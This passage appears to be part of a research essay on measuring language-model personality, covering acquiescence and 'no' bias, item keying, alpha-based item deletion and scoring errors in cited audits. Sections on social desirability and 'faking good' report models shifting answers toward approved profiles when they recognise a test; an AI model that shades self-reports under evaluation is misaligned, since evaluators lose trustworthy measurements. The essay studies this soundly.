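where θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 to +1, m is how far the format shifts it, and s is how gradually the choice changes with the stance. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is torn (θ = 0), it chooses the action 73% of the time in one format and 27% in the other. Where it has a firm view (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The same susceptibility produces a gap of 46 points in one case and 4 in the other.

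This may help explain why Meyer and colleagues found larger biases on risk instruments than on personality scales. They suggest that training data contain more about personality tests than about risk instruments. Both explanations could be true, since a model could give firmer answers to the kinds of questions that appear more often in its training data.

Reasoning before answering reduces some of these biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the preference for a position but left the preference for a word.

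### Do models lean toward "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for human-like acquiescence but reported that models leaned toward "no". Braun gave five models nine classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish, and phrased every question in five ways. The neutral phrasing was a question about what kind of clause a text was, with two possible answers, such as "valid" and "void". The other four were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?".

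Across the 3,394 English questions, changing from the neutral to the plain yes/no version raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. In the "disagree" version, "no" means agreement, yet Braun reported that "no" answers increased there too in four of the five models. Braun concluded that models lean toward the word "no" itself.

The result for the "disagree" question depends on the baseline. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid. All five models gave fewer "no" answers to this question than "valid" answers to the neutral one.

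Braun's counts also allow a test that doesn't need the neutral question. If a model has no preference between the two words, its rates of "yes" to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" should average 50%. The last column below gives the distance from that:

| English questions | Change in "no", plain yes/no version | Change in "no", "disagree" version, as Braun reported it | The same, against the matching option | Lean toward "yes", in points |
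|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +190% | +190% | −52% | +13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +203% | +6% | −73% | +10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +144% | +292% | −46% | +14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +31% | −83% | −85% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +70% | +17% | −31% | −1 |

Four models lean toward "yes", and GPT-4o is almost neutral. Every model rejected the category named in the rephrased questions more often than it did under the neutral question, whether rejecting it took a "no" or a "yes". Because this shift follows the content, a forward-reverse comparison would count it as part of the trait.

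Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The same calculation gives leans from −7 to +17 points in German and from +3 to +31 in Polish. All the texts were legal documents, and classifying a contract clause is different from describing oneself, so the numbers may not apply to personality questionnaires.

On other yes/no questions, models differ in which answer they favour. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, some of the 29 models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no", even when the questions contained no negation. The benchmark measures accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", then uses the lower figure as the model's score, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. Only nine models beat chance.

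### Social desirability

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave the first large demonstration that models shift toward approved answers. They used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items a model saw at once. These are GPT-4's scores:

| | One item at a time | 20 items at a time |
|---|---|---|
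| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved in the socially desirable direction, by 1.2 human standard deviations on average. All the tested models shifted this way, though Llama 2 moved far less than GPT-4. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 what the survey was had about the same effect as showing it five items.

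Salecha and colleagues then rewrote the questionnaire in two versions, one with all items forward-keyed and one with all items reverse-keyed. GPT-4's shift was 1.15 standard deviations on the forward-keyed version and 0.54 on the reverse-keyed version. Since a shift remained in both, they concluded that acquiescence could not fully explain it.

The evidence for social desirability may be even stronger. The standard questionnaire, which mixes both keyings, produced a shift of 1.22, larger than either rewritten version did. If part of the shift were a growing tendency to agree, it should have fallen between the two. The reverse-keyed version relied on negations, which models often handle badly, so its smaller shift may be due to the wording rather than the removal of acquiescence.

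All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the results are relevant to the 56-model comparison because Meyer and colleagues also presented one item per conversation, the condition in which GPT-4's scores were nearest the midpoint. That may be one reason their trait estimates cluster near the midpoint. Presenting items separately can't explain the response bias, because the link between keying and consistency also held when open-weight models had earlier items in context.

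Social desirability bias also appears outside personality tests. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), a small Llama model simulating American survey respondents gave mostly socially approved answers on sensitive topics such as drug addiction, while real people's answers varied more.

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, using about 1,000 everyday scenarios per trait. Each scenario had two high-trait and two low-trait answers in random order, so a preference for answers in a particular position could not consistently shift the scores. Most models gave fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic answers when the prompt presented the test as part of an application to a psychological treatment centre than when it presented the test as a private self-assessment,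 even though the application prompt did not tell them to make a good impression.

An explicit instruction to appear ruthless for a leadership job had a much larger effect, raising Machiavellianism and narcissism by more than 70 percentage points in most models. This shows that models can produce such a profile on request, so the treatment-centre result is better evidence of an unprompted tendency. Balanced keying could not remove either change. The usual remedy is a forced-choice format, which makes respondents choose between equally flattering statements.

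### A stable lean, but mostly within one format

Meyer and colleagues found that some models were biased toward agreement and others toward disagreement. Each model's bias was stable in direction and size, so it isn't noise. It was most stable within a questionnaire and within one type of instrument (self-reports or behavioural tasks), and less stable across questionnaires and instrument types.

If models had a single general habit of agreeing, their bias should match more closely across formats. The weaker match suggests that rating a statement and choosing between lotteries involve partly separate habits, much as the preferred position in Huang's study depended on the labels. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's bias on a personality questionnaire and subtract it from the model's score on a risk task.

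Negation is not the cause either. Removing the negated items changed the correlations between forward and raw reverse means on the personality scales by only −0.03 to +0.08, or at most four percentage points of bias share. Only one of the 30 items in the impulsiveness questionnaire contains an explicit negation, so negation can't explain much there.

Models could also misread the direction of items without a "not", but then a model's bias would often change sign from one trait to another. The bias is stable within questionnaires, which is evidence against misreading as the main explanation.

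### Is post-training responsible?

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations and feedback on the model's answers. Many people would first guess that post-training causes the bias by rewarding models for telling users what they want to hear.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that known effects of post-training don't readily explain the bias. Training that makes models agree too much wouldn't explain biases toward disagreement, which models also show. Training toward socially approved answers should affect the trait estimate rather than the response bias.

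The argument works against one specific explanation, a common push toward agreement that accounts for the differences between models. It doesn't rule out different pushes in different models. Write the assistant's bias as the base model's bias plus a change d from post-training:

$$b_{\text{assistant}} = b_{\text{base}} + d$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(b_{\text{assistant}}) = \mathrm{Var}(b_{\text{base}}) + \mathrm{Var}(d) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(b_{\text{base}}, d)$$

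Suppose four base models have no bias and post-training changes them by +0.8, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.8. The resulting assistants would lean in both directions entirely because of post-training. This could happen if one developer rewards caution and another rewards going along with the user. Post-training could also push every model in the same direction without this showing in the assistants' average. If base models lean toward disagreement by 0.3 on average and post-training shifts each one 0.3 toward agreement, the assistants will be centred on zero. Meyer and colleagues tested only assistants, so their data can't separate the base models' bias from the shared and model-specific effects of post-training.

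One of their other results does provide evidence against post-training as the cause. The proprietary models, which have probably had the most post-training, were the least biased. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. But these models are also the most capable, and capability may have reduced a bias that post-training increased.

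More direct evidence suggests the opposite. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 with its base model. Only the chat version tended to answer opposite wordings of a dilemma with the same word. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, they suggest that fine-tuning may introduce and amplify the bias. They made this comparison for only one model family and one kind of question, but the 56-model study did not compare base and chat versions.

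In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour more broadly. According to The Decoder, they recommend simulating people with base models or models trained specifically on behavioural data. Their result is weaker evidence about response bias because a model can become less human-like without acquiring such a bias.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, showed that fine-tuning can push models in opposite directions. They studied errors of judgement rather than questionnaire answers, including the certainty effect (overvaluing a sure outcome) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable). Scores run from −1 to +1:

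| | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

On the first two measures, the base models scored close to zero and the fine-tuned models fell on opposite sides of zero. The fine-tuned models alone show a two-sided pattern like the one in the 56-model panel, but it would be wrong to infer from this that fine-tuning played no part.

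Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each base model on the data that had produced the other assistant. On these two measures, most of the resulting models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model. Across 32 biases, the models also grouped better by base model (0.104) than by fine-tuning data (0.028), on an index where 1 means perfectly separate groups. Both groupings are loose, and the main experiment covered only two base models. Still, the results suggest that pre-training can determine the direction of a bias that is barely visible until fine-tuning strengthens it.

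Repeating the same experiment with a balanced personality questionnaire would do much to settle what causes response bias. Researchers would fine-tune several base models on each of several data sets, repeat every combination with different random seeds, and estimate b before and after fine-tuning. If post-training causes the bias, b should be near zero in the base models, and its sign after fine-tuning should depend on the data set. If pre-training causes it, b should already be present in the base models and persist whichever data set is used. If b appears only after fine-tuning but its sign depends on the base model, the result would match what Itzhak and colleagues found.

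Base models may not follow the instruction to reply with a number, so the researchers would have to calculate b from the probabilities of the five answers. They would also need several wordings and both orders of the answer scale. Otherwise, a base model's preference for the last option listed could look like a tendency to agree.

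## Can choosing the items change a model's apparent personality?

Choosing the items can change a model's apparent personality if the model has a response bias. The plain score on an instrument is θ + b(1 − 2p), where θ is the trait, b is the bias and p is the share of reverse-keyed items. The score therefore ranges from θ + b when every item is forward-keyed to θ − b when every item is reverse-keyed, a difference of 2b with no change in the trait. In a ten-item instrument, replacing one forward-keyed item with a reverse-keyed one changes the score by 0.2b.

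A researcher can also choose the direction of the shift separately for each trait, even when using only items from respected questionnaires. Suppose a model has a bias of +0.6, an agreeableness of 3.4 and a neuroticism of 3.0. With forward-keyed agreeableness items and reverse-keyed neuroticism items, it scores 4.0 and 2.4 and looks warm and calm. The opposite choice gives scores of 2.8 and 3.6, which make the same model look cold and anxious.

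### Models that change places

Rankings are affected too, because models differ in bias. Here are two invented models on a ten-item instrument:

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Model A (θ = 3.2, b = 0.8) | Model B (θ = 3.6, b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| 3 | 3.52 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 3.50 |

Model B has more of the trait, but Model A scores higher when the instrument has fewer than three reverse-keyed items. Two models swap ranks somewhere between the all-forward and all-reverse versions if they differ more in bias than in trait. These two differ by 0.7 in bias and 0.4 in trait.

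Across the 56 real models compared by Meyer and colleagues, scores from only the forward-keyed items and scores from only the reverse-keyed items for the same trait correlate between −0.61 and −0.81. In people, the two scores correlate between +0.69 and +0.82. Ranking the models by one half of the extraversion items therefore puts them in nearly the opposite order from ranking them by the other half. We calculated the model figures from the correlations between forward means and raw reverse means, since recoding the reverse-keyed answers changes only the sign of these correlations.

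The five models that gave the same answer to every item contribute only a little to this. Without them, the correlations between the two scores run from −0.55 to −0.74, and the bias share is still between 78% and 87%. If scores follow a bell curve, correlations of this size mean that about three in four pairs of models swap places between the two versions. Among people, a quarter of pairs or fewer would swap.

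Researchers are more likely to compare an all-forward test with a balanced one than with an all-reverse one. If noise is negligible, the correlation between the all-forward and balanced scores is the square root of one minus the bias share, which gives 0.31 to 0.44 for the models and 0.92 to 0.95 for people. Using the all-forward test instead of the balanced one therefore changes the ranking of people little, but gives a largely different ranking of this panel of models.

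### Profiles that change shape

In real questionnaires, the proportion of reverse-keyed items differs between scales, so response bias can change the shape of a model's profile. If the proportion were the same on every scale, bias would only raise or lower the whole profile. The table below shows an invented model with a bias of +1 on the 44-item Big Five Inventory and on the 50-item questionnaire that Sühr and colleagues used, both scored with their published keys. The number of reverse-keyed items is in brackets.

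| | Trait | Score on the 44-item inventory | Score on the 50-item questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.3 | 3.90 (2 of 10) | 3.70 (3 of 10) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.6 | 3.71 (4 of 9) | 3.80 (4 of 10) |
| Extraversion | 3.2 | 3.45 (3 of 8) | 3.20 (5 of 10) |
| Agreeableness | 3.5 | 3.61 (4 of 9) | 3.70 (4 of 10) |
| Neuroticism | 2.8 | 3.05 (3 of 8) | 3.40 (2 of 10) |

On the first questionnaire, openness is the model's most prominent trait, and extraversion exceeds neuroticism. On the second, conscientiousness is the most prominent, and neuroticism exceeds extraversion. A reader of the two profiles might conclude that the model's personality depends on context, or that a software update had changed it.

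Response bias distorts the difference between any two trait scores by 2b times the difference in their keying proportions. The distortion disappears when the proportions match, even if they are far from one half. An all-forward questionnaire would therefore preserve this model's profile but make every score one point too high.

### Forward-only and reverse-only profiles

Meyer and colleagues drew such profiles for each of their 56 models and for the average person. They used the 14 instruments with enough forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items: the five personality scales, three facets of impulsiveness, four facets of sensation seeking and two lottery tasks. For each instrument, they calculated one score from the forward-keyed items and another from the recoded reverse-keyed items, then rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. A respondent whose answers depend only on the traits being measured would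 get the same profile from both sets of items.

The average gap between a respondent's two profiles appears to be the bias index reported earlier. The index can't be b on the rescaled score, since b could not exceed 0.5 there and one model reaches 0.99. Read as gaps, its values translate into points on a 1 to 5 scale as follows:

| | Average gap (0 to 1) | Equivalent on a 1 to 5 scale |
|---|---|---|
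| Average person | 0.09 | 0.4 points |
| Least biased model | 0.15 | 0.6 points |
| Proprietary models | 0.23 | 0.9 points |
| Open-weight models | 0.48 | 1.9 points |
| Most biased model | 0.99 | 4.0 points |
| All models, personality scales | 0.30 | 1.2 points |
| All models, risk instruments | 0.51 | 2.0 points |

A shift of 0.9 points is large for a personality score, since people's scores on a Big Five trait typically have a standard deviation of about 0.7. So even for the proprietary models, using forward-keyed rather than reverse-keyed items can change a score by more than the difference between an average person and a fairly unusual one.

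Some of the gap is noise, however. The index ignores the direction of each gap, so random differences between the two sets of items add to it instead of cancelling. For example, a model that tossed a coin for every answer would have no bias, but its average gap would be 0.25 on a facet with five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed two-choice items, like those for sensation seeking. The personality scales have at least 24 items of each kind, so noise matters much less there. This probably explains part of the difference between risk and personality, though tossing a coin on every risk instrument would still not produce 0.51. The human figure contains almost none of this noise because it is an average over the whole sample.

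Two of the risk instruments are also weak evidence on their own. One impulsiveness facet has a single reverse-keyed item, so Meyer and colleagues had to extrapolate its reverse-only score. In Decisions from Description, an item's keying coincides with whether it involves gains or losses, as explained earlier.

In their abstract, Meyer and colleagues write that a model's profile "can be manufactured through item selection". Their study split existing items by keying and compared the halves, but did not search for the set of items that would mislead a reader most. A search could probably produce larger shifts, because it could also pick out individual statements that a model endorses. But picking statements this way also changes people's profiles, so the larger shifts would be little evidence of response bias.

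For the 15 instruments that Meyer and colleagues could not split in this way, users have no second profile to compare with the first.

### Short forms and one-sided questionnaires

Item selection can change a model's apparent personality without anyone intending it. Researchers often use short forms because long questionnaires are expensive to run many times, and a short form can easily lose the balance of the full version. If we drew four items at random from a scale with 30 of each kind, they would be balanced 39% of the time and entirely one-sided 11% of the time. If we drew a Big Five short form this way, all five scales would be balanced less than 1% of the time.

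Test developers choose items more carefully than that, but imbalances remain. The 20-item Mini-IPIP has two forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items for each of four traits. The fifth trait, labelled intellect or imagination, corresponds to openness and has one forward-keyed item and three reverse-keyed ones. A model with an openness of 3.5 and a bias of +0.6 would score 3.20 on this scale and 3.86 on the openness scale of the 44-item inventory. Only the second score would suggest a curious, imaginative model.

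Some questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, includes an 18-item work performance questionnaire with none. Two of its three scales measure good performance and the third measures counterproductive behaviour, such as complaining at work. A simulated employee who agrees with everything therefore looks both highly productive and highly disruptive. A reader who sees all three scores may notice the contradiction, but a reader who sees only the task performance score cannot.

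### Dropping items that lower alpha

Statistical software commonly reports what Cronbach's alpha would be without each item, and researchers use this to remove items that don't fit. When response bias dominates, these are the items with the less common keying.

Take the biased group from the derivation of alpha, in which the trait contributes 0.1 of the variance in an answer, bias 0.6 and noise 0.3. After recoding, items with the same keying correlate at 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and items with opposite keying correlate at 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Now suppose an instrument has six forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items. A forward-keyed item has five partners at 0.7 and four at −0.5, so its average correlation with the other items is 0.17. A reverse-keyed item has three partners at 0.7 and six at −0.5, for an average of −0.10. The reverse-keyed items look faulty, and each one that the researcher deletes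 makes the remaining ones look worse:

| Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items | Alpha | Average correlation of a reverse-keyed item with the rest | Share of score variance due to trait | Score of a model with θ = 3 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.39 | −0.10 | 65% | 3.20 |
| 6 and 3 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 50% | 3.33 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.65 | −0.33 | 35% | 3.50 |
| 6 and 1 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 22% | 3.71 |
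| 6 and 0 | 0.93 | – | 13% | 4.00 |

Deleting four items raises the instrument's alpha from poor to excellent. It also reduces the trait's share of the score from 65% to 13% and makes an average model appear to have one point more of the trait than it does.

With five forward and five reverse items, all ten fit equally badly. Deleting one lowers alpha from 0.26 to 0.24. The remaining items of that kind then fit worst, and deleting a second one raises alpha to 0.33. Which kind is deleted first may depend on chance, so one research team could end up with an all-forward scale and another with an all-reverse scale. The model in the last column would score 4 on the first scale and 2 on the second.

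The same procedure is fairly harmless in people. In the trait-driven group, where the trait contributes 0.3 of the variance and bias 0.05, items with opposite keying still correlate at +0.25, so deleting any item lowers alpha. The procedure goes wrong only when bias varies more than the trait, so psychologists had little reason to worry about it.

Contreras (2026) openly made a correction of this kind in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, a later version of the 25-model study discussed above. The full extraversion scale of the 44-item inventory had such a low alpha that Contreras used only its five forward-keyed items from then on. This raised the average model's extraversion from about 3.65 to 3.89.

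A tendency to agree may also have affected how extraversion correlated with Contreras's own questionnaire about chatbot behaviour. Agreement raises both the forward-only extraversion score and the boldness score, which correlated at +0.53. It lowers the responsiveness score, which correlated with extraversion at −0.47. A shared tendency to agree would produce both the positive and the negative correlation. With only 25 models, though, neither was statistically significant after Contreras corrected for the number of comparisons.

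### Keeping items by their loadings

Researchers who build a new questionnaire usually start with more items than they need and use factor analysis to choose among them. Factor analysis searches for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and gives each item a loading that measures how strongly it follows its group. A negative loading means that answers to the item tend to fall as answers to the rest of the group rise. A researcher can drop such items, with the consequences just described, or keep them and reverse their scoring.

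Flipping seems more careful, because it keeps all the information. But if the group reflects response bias, flipping undoes the recoding. Write t for the trait's distance from the midpoint, θ − m. After recoding, forward-keyed answers lie t + b from the midpoint on average and reverse-keyed answers lie t − b from it. The bias has opposite signs in the two, so the reverse-keyed items get negative loadings. Flipping them turns t − b into b − t, and the average over the whole instrument becomes:

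$$(1-p)(t + b) + p(b - t) = b + (1-2p)\,t$$

The score now contains the full bias, and the trait has the weight that bias would have in a correctly scored test. Perfectly balanced keying, which should have removed the bias, instead removes the trait and leaves only bias in the score.

Contreras shows what this can look like in practice. The original 240 statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, covered 12 candidate dimensions such as compliance, warmth and hedging. Contreras kept a statement if its loading on one group was at least 0.40 in size, ignoring the sign, and its loadings on the other groups were below 0.30. This left 100 statements in five scales:

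| Scale | Items | Written as forward-keyed | Written as reverse-keyed | Effect of agreement on the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 11 | 18 | Lowers it on every item |
| Deference | 26 | 9 | 17 | Lowers it on every item |
| Guardedness | 16 | 6 | 10 | Raises it on every item |
| Boldness | 10 | 8 | 2 | Raises it on every item |
| Verbosity | 19 | 17 | 2 | Raises it on every item |

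Boldness and verbosity lost most of their reverse-keyed items, and Contreras advises treating them as forward-only scales. The other three scales look well mixed. Across all five scales, 49 of the 100 statements are reverse-keyed as written, but after the flipping every scale is completely one-sided.

The seven compliance statements in the responsiveness scale show how this happened. Four describe following the user's instructions (forward-keyed) and three describe using one's own judgement (reverse-keyed). Contreras recoded the answers so that a high number always meant more compliance. If the group had measured compliance, all seven loadings should have had the same sign. Instead, the forward-keyed statements had loadings from −0.49 to −0.61 and the reverse-keyed ones had loadings from +0.44 to +0.80. The sign followed the keying, as it would if models differed mainly in how readily they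 agree. The same was true of all 100 statements, although the direction was reversed in some scales.

There was a reasonable case for using the loadings, because the original keys only give a statement's direction on the dimension for which Contreras wrote it, and the final scales mix statements from many dimensions. For example, a statement about communicating in a functional rather than personable way was reverse-keyed for warmth, but that doesn't determine whether it should count for or against guardedness. The loadings provide a rule for choosing the direction without relying on the researcher's opinion.

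The rule is flawed because it is applied without regard to what the statements mean. A model scores higher on the boldness scale by agreeing that it states things plainly without qualifications, but also by agreeing that it adds reminders about individual differences to simple factual answers. It scores higher on the guardedness scale by agreeing that it treats ambiguous requests as risky, but also by agreeing that it focuses more on likely outcomes than on rare dangers. A reader who chose each statement's scoring direction from its wording would probably have reversed some of these.

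The resulting profiles are easy to misread. Gemma 3 27B scored as the least responsive of the 25 models, at 1.49, and the most verbose, at 4.35. Agreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness statements lowers the responsiveness score, so 1.49 means that Gemma's average answer to them was 4.51. Several of these statements describe giving short answers and stopping once the question is answered, while many of the verbosity statements describe adding unrequested background and caveats. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored as the most responsive model because its average answer to the same 29 statements was only 2.21.

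In another example, every model scored below 2 on Deference, which Contreras interprets as a rejection of deferential self-descriptions. In the raw answers, every model agreed strongly with 26 mostly flattering statements, such as that it matches the length of its reply to the question and corrects its errors directly. A tendency to agree, social desirability and accurate self-description could each explain those answers equally well.

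A single general tendency to agree can't explain all the profiles. Gemma was close to average on boldness and guardedness, although agreeing with statements raises both scores. The models may have separate tendencies to agree with different kinds of statement, and some of those may reflect real differences in behaviour. The evidence on stable dispositions addresses whether the scales predict behaviour.

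The selected items passed the usual checks for bad item selection. The scales had alphas of 0.93 to 0.97. Contreras chose the items using half of the repeated runs and recalculated the alphas on the other half, where they were almost the same. Splitting the runs protects against choosing items that fit by luck in one set of answers, but it can't detect a stable response bias, because the same 25 models, with the same biases, produced both halves.

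An error in an earlier version of the study shows how much the scoring direction matters. Contreras had flipped certain items when calculating the alphas, but not when calculating the scores used to test validity. For guardedness, the scores with and without flipping correlated at −0.42, so models that looked more guarded than average under one rule tended to look less guarded under the other, even though their answers to the 16 statements were the same. Correcting the error also removed a positive relationship between self-reported guardedness and behaviour that the earlier version had reported.

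### Unreversed answers in an audit of synthetic employees

Forgetting to recode reverse-keyed items has the same effect as flipping items by their loadings. The raw answers to those items enter the average, and the score becomes the midpoint plus b + (1 − 2p)t. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found this mistake in the August 2026 audit of synthetic survey respondents and corrected it in October.

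The audit compares language models with 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items about work and organisational change. Each model receives the profile of a real employee, including age, education and position, and answers as that person. Thirteen items are reverse-keyed, five of the 18 on attitudes toward change and eight of the 15 on engagement with change. The original scoring reversed the employees' answers to these items but not the models'. On the engagement-with-change scale, 1 − 2p is −0.07, where p is the share of reverse-keyed items, so an unreversed score reflects almost none of the trait.

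One item shows how the error could make the wrong models look accurate. Employees averaged 1.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", which becomes 4.14 after recoding. If a model matched them exactly but its 1.86 was not recoded, it would have looked 2.28 points off. Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86, so it tended to agree that the employees resist new ideas. It would have looked only 0.28 points off without recoding its answer, but it is 2 points off after recoding.

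The October audit included 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. Microsoft-Decision-1 was the only one whose answers to reverse-keyed items were closer to the human answers before the correction than after. Its answers to forward-keyed items were slightly lower than people's, so it seems to misread reversed statements rather than agree with everything. A test without reverse-keyed items would not have revealed this problem.

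The correction changed the order of the text-generating models on the audit's overall similarity score. MiniMax M3 now leads with 0.813 out of 1, and GPT-5.4 mini, the original audit's headline model, has 0.743. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė corrected the totals of the statistical baselines at the same time, but that shouldn't affect how the models rank against each other, so the recoding probably caused the new order. The differences between MiniMax M3 and 12 other models are within sampling noise, so its lead is not secure.

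In another test, run with and without the recoding, they used each model's synthetic answers to fit an equation that predicts work performance from attitudes toward change and work engagement, then applied it to real employees. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the equation does no better than guessing the average for everyone, and a negative value means it does worse. An equation fitted to real employees reached an R² of 0.28.

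| | R² without recoding | R² with recoding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Decider v1 27B | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.61 | −1.79 |

Without recoding, GPT-6 Luna Decisions was narrowly the best of the decision models, but none of them was useful. With recoding, Jev 1.13 was best and did as well as the equation fitted to real people. GPT-5.4 mini got much worse, so recoding did not improve every model's results. The test uses one split of the human data and 100 synthetic employees per model, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn against reading much into differences below about 0.1. The top three models were therefore nearly tied before recoding, but Jev's improvement of 0.27 is well above that threshold.

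They advise checking the direction of reverse-keyed items on both sides of every comparison, and note that a single item with an obvious answer, such as the one about resisting new ideas, is enough to catch a mismatch. This check can't catch scoring errors in questionnaires without reverse-keyed items, such as those on work performance and work engagement that supply the other 35 items in the audit.

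## Which test designs can separate trait from bias?

The reverse-keyed items in the audit of synthetic employees revealed problems that a questionnaire keyed in only one direction would have hidden. Reverse-keying half the items is the oldest way to control response bias, but psychologists who test people have long complained that reverse-keyed items also cause problems.

### What reverse-keyed items cost in people

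Reversed wording can make a single trait look like two. Factor analyses of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale tend to group the positive and negative statements separately, as if they measured two kinds of self-esteem. Marsh (1996), in *Positive and Negative Global Self-Esteem*, compared the one-trait and two-trait explanations and found essentially one trait, plus an effect of the negative wording. Negatively worded items are also worse at telling respondents apart, according to *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for test developers that recommends using them sparingly.

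Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, go further and advise against reversing items at all. They analysed the answers of 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease to a 20-item fatigue questionnaire. Ten items ask about fatigue ("I tire easily") and ten about fitness ("I feel fit"). If reversal prevented bias, they reasoned, two items with the same content and opposite directions should correlate more strongly than two items with the same direction and slightly different content. These are the averages over ten pairs of each kind, after recoding:

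| Pair of items | Correlation | Answers at least three points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, opposite direction | 0.63 | 5.4% |
| Different content, same direction | 0.65 | 5.0% |
| Different content, opposite direction | 0.59 | 6.7% |

Changing the direction did about as much damage as changing the content. Van Sonderen and colleagues blame inattention and confusion.

However, a slight tendency to agree would produce the same pattern, because it strengthens correlations between same-direction items and weakens those between opposite ones. Within the questionnaire's five subscales, same-direction items had a mean correlation of 0.65 and opposite ones 0.60. If response bias caused the whole gap, the bias share is (0.65 − 0.60) / (2 × 0.65), or about 4%. Some of the consistency lost by reversing items would then never have been due to the trait, which is how Meyer and colleagues reply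 to this literature. The patients' answers can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the loss of consistency is small, since the full questionnaire still had an alpha of 0.95.

Van Sonderen and colleagues also argue against balancing on grounds that don't depend on the data. If a very tired patient agrees with everything, a questionnaire made up only of items that describe fatigue gives roughly the right score, while a balanced one gives the midpoint. Balancing improves the score of a fit patient who agrees with everything only by making the tired patient's score less accurate.

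This is correct for respondents who ignore the content completely, like the five models that gave one answer to all 300 personality items. It doesn't hold for a respondent who leans half a point toward agreement, because their balanced score is right at any level of fatigue. Van Sonderen and colleagues also accept that reversed items can at least detect acquiescence, which is a large part of what we need for language models.

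In *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, Weijters and Baumgartner (2012) review the literature and 1,330 items from marketing research. They would keep reversed items, with caution, partly because such items cover more of what a trait involves.

### Weak readers and weak models

In humans, mixing positively and negatively worded items works worst for people who read poorly. Steinmann (2024), in *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items*, reports that studies flag between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering opposite items too similarly. In one international assessment, the figure for fourth-graders was 2% in Sweden and 36% in Honduras. These respondents might be careless, which mixed wording would help detect, or they might answer inconsistently because they lack the skill to handle the reversed wording. Across 38 countries, fourth-graders were inconsistent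 more often than eighth-graders, which suggests that lack of skill is the cause. Steinmann therefore recommends using only positively worded items, especially for weak readers.

Small language models are plausibly weak readers too, but I don't think the recommendation carries over. An education survey needs data from every child, including those who struggle with "I am not good at mathematics", whereas a researcher who profiles models doesn't need a score for every model. If a model can't distinguish a statement from its opposite, its score means little, and removing the reversed items would keep that score while removing the evidence that it is unreliable.

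Better wording does help. Van Sonderen and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 2,000 items in which 81% of the reversed ones were simple negations. Steinmann prefers unambiguous antonyms. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, in *Misresponse to survey questions*, distinguish errors that come from reversal, from negation and from opposite concepts. An instrument can separate the first two by negating some forward-keyed items as well. Here is an extravert with θ = 4 and no response bias who overlooks every "not":

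| Statement | Keying | Correct answer | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am talkative | Forward | 4 | 4 |
| I am quiet | Reverse | 2 | 2 |
| I am not talkative | Reverse | 2 | 4 |
| I am not quiet | Forward | 4 | 2 |

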